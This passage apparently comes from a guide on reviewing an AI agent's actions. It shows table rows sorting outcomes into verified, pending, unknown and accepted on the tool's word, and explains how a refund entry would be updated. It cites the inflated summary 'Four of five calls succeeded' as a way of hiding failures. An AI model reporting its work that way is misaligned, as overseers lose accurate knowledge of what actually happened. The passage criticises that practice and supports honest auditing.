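| 3 | Verified: customers' mail servers took 481 notices, 12 bounced, and there were no extra recipients. Pending: 7 notices, next check Thursday 09:00. |
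| 4 | Unknown: $0 or $2,000 refunded, or $4,000 if a hidden retry paid twice. Provider's ledger not yet opened. |
| 5 | Accepted on the tool's word: ticket relabelled. Response "Success", ticket not opened. |

If the ledger then shows one $2,000 refund to the right customer, the fourth entry becomes "Verified: the provider issued one refund", with the credit to the customer's card pending. If the reviewer can't get into the ledger, the entry stays "unknown". The checks that Mansoor and colleagues describe likewise return true, false or unknown, so an inconclusive read doesn't count as a failure.

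A summary of the review should keep the four terms separate. "Four of five calls succeeded" would hide the three unchanged prices and the 12 bounced notices, and would count the ticket as a success although nobody had opened it.
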